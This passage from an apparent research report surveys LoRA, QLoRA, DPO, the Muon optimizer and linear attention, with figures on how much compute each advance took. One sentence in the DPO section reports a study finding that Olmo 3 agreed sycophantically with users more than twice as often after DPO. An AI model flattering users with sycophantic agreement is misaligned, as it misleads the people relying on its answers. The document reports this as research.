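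Rounding the weights makes a model somewhat less accurate, but training the LoRA matrices seems to make up for the loss. Averaged over four sizes of LLaMA and two training datasets, QLoRA models with 4-bit weights scored 53.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 16-bit LoRA models scored 53.0. Models that used a standard 4-bit format scored 52.2. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, because fully fine-tuning larger ones would have required more than one server. For the 65-billion-parameter model, they showed that QLoRA matched ordinary LoRA, but not that either matched full fine-tuning.

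The QLoRA group also corrected the original LoRA recipe. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, adapting only the query and value matrices fell short of full fine-tuning, but adapting every layer closed the gap. Finding this took many runs, which QLoRA made cheap. The group trained more than 1,000 models. If each had taken 24 hours on one GPU, as its largest chatbot did, 1,000 runs would have occupied eight GPUs for about four months, though many of the models were much smaller.

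That chatbot, Guanaco 65B, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figure overstates its ability. The margin of error was over four points, and Dettmers and colleagues warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 63.4 to 62.2. The model had learned to answer like a chatbot, but apparently without gaining any knowledge beyond what it had from pretraining, which Meta had paid for.

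### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, tested LoRA more systematically. The experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, and the best learning rate (the size of each training step) was searched for separately in every condition. On ordinary instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Lower-rank LoRA kept pace at first but then fell behind, apparently because it ran out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

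LoRA did well only when it had enough trained parameters for the amount of information in the data and was applied to all layers, particularly the large feed-forward blocks between attention layers, which contain most of a model's parameters. Applying it to attention alone, as Hu and colleagues had done, gave worse results even with the same number of trained parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and in some tests large batches of data hurt its performance more.

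LoRA saves computation as well as memory. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning does three operations of N² steps each: computing the output, passing the error back to earlier layers, and working out how to change each weight. Freezing the matrix removes the third operation, while LoRA's own matrices add 6Nr steps, so the total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 12,288 and r = 8, LoRA takes 67% as many steps as full fine-tuning, which would make training about 50% faster if speed depended only on the number of steps. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 33%, from 32.5 tokens per second per GPU with full fine-tuning to 43.1 with LoRA.

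In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The most striking result was that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Schulman attributes this to how little information a reward provides. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt for right or wrong, yield 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. The same estimate for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives 5.3 million bits, and Schulman predicted that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its training. The argument applies only to methods that learn from a single reward at the end of each attempt. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses an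 even smaller relative of LoRA that can reduce the learned update to a single number.

Other groups' results are more mixed. In *SRPO* (2026), a study of training models to learn from their own mistakes, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition with about a third of the GPU memory. But in *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), LoRA's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128. Two variants of LoRA stayed stable over a wider range of settings and were competitive with full fine-tuning. Schulman had chosen the best learning rate for every rank, so tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, if LoRA fails abruptly at some settings, it is less convenient than Schulman's results suggest. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning researchers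 had mostly used standard LoRA, even though variants had done better in other kinds of fine-tuning.

LoRA can also fall clearly short of full fine-tuning in supervised training. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 100,000 examples each of mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning scored 61.7% on mathematics and 35.6% on code, while rank-8 LoRA scored 59.6% and 27.9%. Rank 8 may have been too low for that much data, which would fit Schulman's account.

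Two models can get equal scores and still have learned different things. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions to a weight matrix, which full fine-tuning doesn't do, and that these directions cause the model to forget some of what it learned in pre-training. Models fine-tuned with LoRA forget less overall than fully fine-tuned ones, but the harm can build up when a developer fine-tunes the same model repeatedly.

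### Learning from preferences

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. People find it easier to compare two summaries, for example, than to write a perfect one, so preference data is often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

Before DPO, the standard way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers started with a model that had already learned to imitate good answers, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), to make the first model produce answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty kept the first model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. The procedure was often unstable,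 and it required holding several models in memory and generating new answers throughout training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same objective leads to a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the frozen starting model. The reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is. The usual assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

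P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximises the following average over its own answers:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new model π* by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r ÷ β) and dividing by whatever number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

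π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

Knowing this formula doesn't help directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the model:

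r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Human choices depend on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is:

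loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Each log-probability is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so large negative numbers are normal. The table shows the loss before training and after two possible changes to the model. The margin is the quantity inside σ.

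| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer more likely, rejected one less | −37 | −43 | 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Both answers less likely | −42 | −50 | 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1.0 | 0.313 |

The last row shows a weakness in DPO's loss, which depends only on the gap between the two answers and so can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The lost probability may go to answers that nobody has rated. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which a model can minimise the DPO loss while putting 90% of its probability on an answer that the starting model never gives. PPO's penalty rules this out. DPO's derivation correctly describes the ideal solution, but a limited set of pairs isn't enough to determine it.

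### DPO's original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. They trained GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews and GPT-J, with 6 billion, to summarise Reddit posts. They used 170,000 rated dialogues to train Pythia-2.8B to answer users. The comparison methods included PPO, plain training on the preferred answers, and generating up to 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

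In the film-review test, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the group could measure exactly how well each method did. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at any given distance from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward. In the summary test, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges shown summaries from both methods chose DPO's 58% of the time.

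The dialogue test was less conclusive. The only PPO model available for comparison did no better than the untuned model, so the group used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO. DPO performed about as well as this stand-in. The group left models larger than 6 billion parameters to future work.

These experiments needed little compute. Running DPO's frozen starting model adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6 for training. If a prompt and answer together average 300 tokens, one pass through the dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B takes about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or 12 minutes on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. The education company DeepLearning.AI praised the work in a letter titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. The experiments relied on expensive work by other organisations, which had pre-trained the models, and by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had collected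 the human ratings for the summaries and dialogues.

### DPO from Llama 3 to 2026

Meta used DPO in Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, nearly seventy times as many as GPT-J. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO and similar algorithms, but DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is good evidence that a result from small models carried over to a much larger one, but Meta also adapted the method. It added a safeguard to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling, and it trained in rounds, mostly on recent preference data gathered with the best models from earlier rounds.

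Open models still use DPO, now usually as a middle stage of post-training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI first train the model to imitate good answers, then apply DPO, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. They report gains from each step. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues describe the same order for AMD's Instella-MoE in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). That model sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised sub-networks. During DPO, the team had to switch off the mechanism that balances the workload across sub-networks to keep the choice of sub-networks from drifting.

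The preference data used for DPO has changed more than the loss function. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs were labelled without anyone or any model judging the answers. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the answer marked as better, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the other. This is much cheaper than paying people, but it can train unwanted behaviour into the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning didn't remove this behaviour.

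Some developers skip preference training when programs can check the model's answers. The model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from imitation to reinforcement learning because every training prompt has an automatic test of correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, calls reward-driven training for reasoning and agents the "last, hardest mile". DPO remains useful when reward-driven training is too expensive. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) uses about 21,000 preference pairs to train a research agent, which avoids the cost of having the agent act during training.

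### DPO against online reinforcement learning

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns from answers collected before training. Reinforcement learning is online, since the model keeps generating new answers as it improves. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference separately from the choice of loss. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they ran DPO in three ways: offline, with fresh answers from an updated model every few steps, and fully online. They compared these with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

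| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Chat answers preferred to a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Training on newly generated answers mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. This helps explain why Meta, which renewed its data between rounds, did well with DPO in 2024. It also means that the version of DPO Rafailov and colleagues proposed, which takes the least compute, gives up much of the possible gain. Generating new answers brings back computation that DPO had removed, but updating the model only occasionally lets many machines generate answers in parallel, and training on two answers per prompt takes less memory than training on a whole group.

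The study used only one starting model, and OpenAI models rather than people judged the chat answers. It also used at least 40 H200 GPUs, a newer chip than the H100, so a compute-poor group could not have run it in the same form.

### Wider access and a more capable frontier

LoRA and QLoRA mainly let more people do what large developers already do, rather than making the best models better or cheaper to produce. Full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model needs more than 780 GB of memory, so a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs couldn't do it without moving data in and out of slower memory. With QLoRA, the same machine could complete 56 one-day runs in a week, with one run on each GPU at a time.

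For a large developer that can afford full fine-tuning, the direct saving is small. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 56 days training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including nine days of post-training. If LoRA had cut those nine days by a third, the total would have fallen to 53 days, making training about 1.06 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because LoRA doesn't speed up generating answers, which takes much of the time in reinforcement learning. The possible saving grows as developers devote more of their compute to post-training, but a one-third cut can't make training more than 1.5 times as fast. LoRA does little for pre-training, which uses far more data than the small matrices can absorb.

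The evidence that DPO advanced the frontier is stronger than it is for LoRA, at least among open models. Meta had enough compute to use PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO because it worked better and needed less compute. The size of that gain is unknown, and it was limited to one stage of post-training, which costs far less than pre-training. Without DPO, Meta would presumably have used PPO, and Llama 3 would have been somewhat worse or more expensive. It is unknown whether developers of closed models benefited in the same way.

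Wider access may also speed up progress indirectly, by increasing the number of people who can run useful experiments. In one small example, a university group working with single GPUs corrected LoRA's recipe. It found that every layer needed adapting, two years before Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this with a larger set of tests. Automated researchers would also benefit, since each could test fine-tuning ideas on a large model with a single GPU. But they would still depend on someone else to pre-train that model, and LoRA would not help them much in finding better pre-training methods.

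## Muon and linear attention, small-scale ideas later tested on large models

Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates changes to a model's weights. Linear attention replaces a language model's growing store of past tokens with a memory of fixed size. Both alter what a model learns, so unlike FlashAttention they need testing at scale. They also apply mainly to pre-training, so developers can't test them cheaply by adapting someone else's model, as they can with LoRA or DPO. Small groups did much of the early work on both methods. Companies then paid for the large runs and found problems that hadn't appeared in the small experiments.

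### How AdamW and Muon change a weight matrix

At each training step, AdamW, the variant of Adam that is standard for language models, uses its two running averages, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), to change each weight w:

w_new = w − η × (m ÷ √v + λ × w)

Here η is the learning rate, and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight with a steady gradient move by about η, whether that gradient is large or small. AdamW updates each weight separately, without using its position in the matrix.

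Muon works on the whole matrix. It first combines recent gradients into a momentum matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A few patterns tend to dominate the momentum matrix. Muon then gives all the patterns roughly equal strength, which is called orthogonalizing the matrix.

Suppose the momentum for a 2 by 2 matrix is (5, 4; 4, 5), where the semicolon separates the rows. It is the sum of two patterns:

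(5, 4; 4, 5) = 9 × (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

The strong pattern responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weak pattern responds to their difference. Setting both strengths to 1 gives (1, 0; 0, 1), so the model learns as much about the difference as about the sum. With steady gradients, AdamW would move all four weights equally, by (1, 1; 1, 1), which is twice the strong pattern and none of the weak one.

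Finding the patterns exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides the momentum by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and applies this formula five times:

X_new = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The formula leaves the patterns unchanged but turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The strengths in the example change as follows.

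| Step | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 1.098 | 1.134 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.753 |

The strengths start at a ratio of nine to one and end up nearly equal, though they never settle at 1. Muon's developers chose coefficients that raise weak patterns quickly and found that the remaining error did no harm. The program multiplies the resulting update, about (0.73, −0.03; −0.03, 0.73), by the learning rate and subtracts the product from the weights. AdamW still handles the input and output layers and any parameters that aren't matrices.

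### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants have eight H100s and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, the loss reached by a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. They can change almost anything except the data, and they must run their program enough times to show that it reaches the target reliably. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of the contest, notes that entries may use no more than about 124 million active parameters per token.

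| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45.0 | Starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and position encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer inputs |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |

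A 24.9-minute run uses 3.3 GPU-hours, which costs $5 to $10 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. The contributors also used Muon to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning after 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours when trained with AdamW. These experiments put Muon well within the compute-poor category, although the cost of the failed attempts is unknown. Yuchen Jin, one of the contributors, supplied most of the GPU time.

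The contest also made a small-scale result easier to trust. Many proposed replacements for AdamW had looked good only because researchers compared them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In the speedrun, anyone who could match Muon's results with AdamW could have switched back and claimed a record, because AdamW takes less time per step. Seven different researchers set the next 12 records, and none of them switched back.

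Muon's main idea, orthogonalizing gradients, dates back to at least 2015. A 2022 version performed worse than a well-tuned older optimizer. That version orthogonalized each gradient before averaging, while Muon averages first, which worked better in the contributors' tests. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, then at MIT, suggested the fast Newton–Schulz method while studying Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer. If more people had tried variations, they might well have found the right combination sooner, which somewhat supports step 4 of the argument.

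But inventions like this were rare. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, which were set by 36 contributors. Muon was the only invention among the first 20. Over the whole contest, ideas imported from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and inventions by 1.6. Much of the progress therefore came from combining methods that other people had already developed, sometimes at far greater expense.

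### What Moonshot added

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published the first large test of Muon in February 2025 (Liu, Su et al., *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*). The researchers found that the original version of Muon lost its advantage as models and datasets grew. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but some weights kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer represent them accurately. Adding AdamW's weight decay solved this, and the model finished with a lower loss than with either plain Muon or AdamW.

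Weight decay had looked harmful in the speedrun, so anyone relying on that small test alone would have left out something large models needed. Srivastava (2025), in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*, reports that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good at that scale because short runs end before the weights grow too large. A gentler form, which shrinks a weight only when the update isn't already doing so, later helped set a record.

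Moonshot's other change concerned the size of the update. An orthogonalized matrix with A rows and B columns has min(A, B) singular values, all equal to 1. The squares of its entries therefore add up to min(A, B), and since there are A × B entries, the average square is 1 ÷ max(A, B). A typical entry is 1/64 in a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, but only 1/128 in one of 4,096 by 16,384. Larger matrices thus learn more slowly, and small ones can become unstable. Moonshot cancelled this effect and matched the typical size of AdamW's updates, about 0.2 to 0.4:

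W_new = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λ × W)

Here O is the orthogonalized momentum. This rule lets developers reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW, which avoids a compute-heavy search. PyTorch now offers both Jordan's original scaling and Moonshot's version.

Muon also needed new software to run on many machines. ZeRO splits the optimizer's data across GPUs, which works for AdamW, but Muon needs the complete matrix to compute an update. Moonshot's program therefore gathers the pieces, computes the update on each GPU, and keeps only the part that GPU needs. This increases communication by at most 25%. Muon saves memory because it keeps one running average per weight, while AdamW keeps two. In a later test with Kimi K2 on 256 GPUs, Nvidia found that Muon was only very slightly slower than AdamW.

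Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it solved 37.2% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 29.3% for an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. On MMLU, Moonlight scored 60.4% and the AdamW model 60.2%, and the AdamW model did better on one reasoning test. Liu and colleagues also found that Muon had spread learning across more patterns in over 90% of the weight matrices, as expected from its design.

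Another problem appeared only as Moonshot prepared Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. In a mid-sized trial run, some attention scores grew beyond 1,000, which can make training unstable. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes a fix called QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices that produce an attention head's queries and keys when the head's largest score exceeds 100. If the largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both matrices, and since each score is a product of a query and a key, the score falls to 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

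Other developers adopted Muon too. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and METR adds GLM-4.5. DeepSeek-V4 also uses Moonshot's scaling rule, with a factor of 0.18 instead of Kimi K2's 0.2, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). All of these models are open-weight. Jordan now works at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence about which optimizer OpenAI uses.

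### Polar Express

Muon originally applied the same polynomial at every step, even though each step changes the matrix. After one step the weak patterns are already stronger, so a different polynomial would work better for the next. Noah Amsel, David Persson, Robert Gower and a colleague, at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, worked out the best polynomial for each step. Their method, Polar Express, is mostly classical numerical mathematics, and the main result needed a proof more than a large computer.

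Srivastava used Polar Express to set a speedrun record in 2025, and the method has remained part of the winning program. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* gives a later record of 1.23 minutes and quotes Amsel as saying that larger, frontier-scale models also use the method. The article doesn't name any of those models, and the foundation runs the Flatiron Institute, so it is describing its own researchers' success.

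How accurate the orthogonalization must be depends on the model's size. Magakyan and colleagues, all at MIT, trained models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the singular values of the momentum. These shrank as the models grew, which makes them harder to raise to 1. In most layers they fell roughly as model size to the power −0.25, but in some late layers the exponent was as steep as −0.96. If those trends continued from 2.8 billion to a trillion parameters, typical singular values would fall to 23% of their starting level in most layers and to 0.4% in the worst ones.

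Five steps would then leave many patterns in the late layers almost unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten. The MIT group's own tests suggest that orthogonalizing the strongest half of the patterns is nearly enough, so five steps could still be enough for most layers. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the GPT-2-style test models, and DeepSeek-V4 has a different structure from them. But the study shows that a university group can sometimes predict a problem in large models without training one, if it measures how the problem's cause changes with model size.

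### How large is Muon's gain?

Liu and colleagues estimate that Muon needs about 52% of the computation AdamW needs to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They tuned AdamW carefully and gave Muon the same settings, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Muon. The estimate comes from five model sizes between 399 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the formulas they fitted suggest that the gain may shrink with scale:

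Muon's loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW's loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

C is the training compute, apparently in the common unit of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain of about 2.09 × C^(−0.037), which is 2.0 for the largest test model and 1.4 for Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Kimi K2 estimate is too uncertain to serve as a forecast, because it extrapolates the curves over a factor of more than 8,000 in compute, and changing one exponent by 0.002 would remove the decline. Nobody has published a direct measurement at frontier scale.

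Other estimates vary widely. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim in *Muon* that models trained with it learn over 30% more from the same data, for less than 3% extra time. In a separate study, also titled *Muon*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) trained models with 30 to 200 million parameters and reached AdamW's loss with 48% to 52% of the computation. But they also say the company Essential AI found a much smaller saving of 10% to 15% fewer tokens, which would be a gain of only 1.1 to 1.2 times.

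Essential AI's paper, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), emphasises a different benefit: Muon kept its advantage over AdamW even with batches of up to 16 million tokens. Developers can finish training sooner by spreading each step over more GPUs and processing more text per step, but beyond some batch size the model learns less from each token. Muon's advantage at large batch sizes can therefore help a company with many GPUs shorten a run, but it matters much less to a group with eight GPUs.

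At the other extreme, Muon can lose to AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou et al., 2026) compared the two optimizers on a single A100, using language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters. With equal data, Muon reached a lower final loss in every run. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead in average loss over the run, by 7.0% on the smaller model and 3.4% on the larger one. Muon's updates took more than half the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW's.

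A short calculation explains much of the difference. For a square matrix of width m, five Newton–Schulz steps take at most 30m³ operations. Training on a batch of B tokens takes 6m²B operations for the same matrix, so Muon's relative overhead is:

30m³ ÷ 6m²B = 5m ÷ B

Akhtar and colleagues used only 4,096 tokens per step, so the overhead works out to 31% for their smaller model, which has a width of 256, and 47% for their larger one, which has a width of 384. It is 0.7% in the speedrun, which has a width of 768 and uses about 524,000 tokens per step, and would be about 0.5% for a model the size of the largest Llama 3. The rest of the slowdown that Akhtar and colleagues measured probably comes from small matrices and unoptimised code. They warn against applying their timings to large models. Their experiment shows how a very small test can lead researchers to reject a method that works well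 in bigger runs.

When Liu and colleagues used Muon to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it did slightly worse than Adam on all four tests. Muon seems to work best on models that were also pre-trained with it, so a group that could only fine-tune someone else's model would have missed its value.

### A memory of fixed size

The key-value cache of standard attention grows with the length of the text. Linear attention avoids this by removing the softmax. Each past value then gets a weight equal to the plain product of its key with the current query q. Because this is ordinary multiplication, the program can add up the products of values and keys in advance:

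S_new = S + v kᵀ

output = S_new q

S is a d × d matrix, where d is the length of a key. If d is 128, S holds 16,384 numbers per attention head. Standard attention stores 256 new numbers per head for each token, so it reaches that total after 64 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, it holds about 1,560 times as many numbers as S.

The drawback is that the matrix can't store everything exactly. It returns a value exactly only if that value's key doesn't overlap with the other keys, and in a space with 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can avoid overlapping. In a longer text, old and new information mix. A 2020 paper by Angelos Katharopoulos and others, mostly at Swiss research institutions, made linear attention widely known, but models that used it predicted text less well than ordinary Transformers.

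State-space models arrived at a similar design from control theory, which describes a system by a fixed set of numbers that change over time. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton, the lead developer of FlashAttention, introduced Mamba in December 2023. Earlier state-space models updated their memory in the same way for every token. In Mamba the update depends on the token, so the model can learn to keep a name and discard a filler word. A simplified version, Mamba-2, multiplies the old memory by a number α between 0 and 1 before adding new information:

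S_new = α × S + v kᵀ

Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024, can also correct a single entry without fading the rest. It looks up what the memory currently returns for a key and adds only the difference from the new value:

S_new = α × S + β × (v − α × S k) kᵀ

The model chooses α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. Suppose the memory returns 10 for some key of length 1, the new value is 4, and α is 1. Simple linear attention then returns 14 for that key. Gated DeltaNet returns 4 if β is 1, or 7 if β is 0.5.

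Gated DeltaNet's origins are less academic than Mamba's. Its first author, Songlin Yang, was a doctoral student at MIT but did the work as an intern at Nvidia, where both co-authors worked. The experiments were still small. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which would take about three days per model on eight H100s. Mamba's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take 18 days on eight H100s or about two months on eight A100s. That is close to the limit of what a compute-poor group can do.

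### Hybrid models and a reversal

In 2024, Nvidia tested Mamba at a size that universities couldn't afford, training 8-billion-parameter models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Training one of these models on 3.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 months on eight H100s. Models with no attention layers matched or beat the Transformer on many tests but did worse when they had to copy from the input or learn from examples in it, as one would expect from their limited memory. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers and Mamba-2 in 43% beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests.

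Large developers have since mostly built hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four attention layers and standard attention in the fourth, and Alibaba kept this design for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses the same proportion with a modified version of Gated DeltaNet, in which different parts of the memory can fade at different rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers cuts the store of past keys and values by 75%. Most of the benefit comes when a model reads or writes long texts, so figures for pre-training efficiency largely exclude it.

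MiniMax, by contrast, moved away from linear attention. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, used a form of it in seven of every eight layers, but its M2 model returned to standard attention in every layer later that year. The company explained that its hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but that larger ones were weaker at multi-step reasoning. This shows that smaller experiments can mislead even a company, but not that all hybrids have this weakness, since MiniMax used a simpler memory than Gated DeltaNet.

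### What each stage cost

The table compares single training runs at different stages. The contributors measured the speedrun time, and the other times are estimates for eight H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Run | Who ran it | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, 1.5-billion-parameter test | Speedrun contributors | 10 hours |
| Muon, test of weight decay | Moonshot | 2 days |
| Gated DeltaNet, largest model | MIT and Nvidia | 3 days |
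| Mamba, largest model | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | 18 days |
| Muon, Moonlight | Moonshot | 9 months |
| Mamba-2, 8-billion-parameter hybrid | Nvidia | 20 months |
| Muon, Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 30 years |

A small group found Muon and a well-funded company made it work at scale, but not every improvement required the company's resources. The run that showed the need for weight decay would have taken two days on the speedrun's hardware, and other people working on Muon added it at about the same time. A compute-poor group could also have derived the scaling rule, which follows from a few lines of algebra. But few outsiders could have paid for the run that revealed the problem QK-Clip solves.

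Muon is better evidence for step 2 of the argument than FlashAttention's later versions or LoRA, since even a 1.4-fold gain in pre-training would save a large developer a great deal of compute. Its development is also an obvious example for automated researchers to follow. At $5 to $10 a run, they could try thousands of optimizers in a contest like the speedrun for the price of a few GPUs. But the speedrun favoured leaving out weight decay and rewarded some tricks that Jordan himself considers unlikely to scale. Sorting through more candidates would therefore require more runs at Moonlight's size or above, each of which would occupy an eight-GPU machine for most of a year.

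## Advances that took industrial-scale compute

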